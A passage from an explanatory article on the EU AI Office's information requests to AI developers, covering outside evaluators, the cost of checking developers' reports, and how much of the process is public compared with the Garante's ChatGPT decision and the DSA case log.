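Outside evaluators could do part of the checking, and the Code of Practice already asks developers to use them. The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need (European Commission). An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer is better than none, but the letter goes further and demands a public authority that can also check the evaluator.

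The main objection to the letter is that verification would take up the time of specialists whom the Office badly needs elsewhere. Repeating even one difficult test can take weeks. Still, two or three checks a year would probably improve the accuracy of many more reports.

### What the public can see

In August the Commission said how many companies it had written to but would not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic about six weeks later. Outsiders know the contents of the requests mainly from her speeches and interviews, and from Mätzler.

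By contrast, the Garante's final decision on ChatGPT sets out its objections, the nine conditions for restoring the service, and the dates of its questions and OpenAI's answers. It appeared only at the end of the case, so it would be unfair to expect as much detail from the AI Office after four months. The Commission's log of cases under the Digital Services Act is a better comparison because it lists even information requests that have not led to a case, such as those to Amazon.

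Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed answer about how a developer protects its models would help thieves, and a company that has only received questions has not been found to have done anything wrong. Neither reason applies to the date OpenAI filed its report about the wiki. Publishing that date would reveal nothing about the company's security, and other developers would learn whether the Commission accepts a delay of days, weeks or months.
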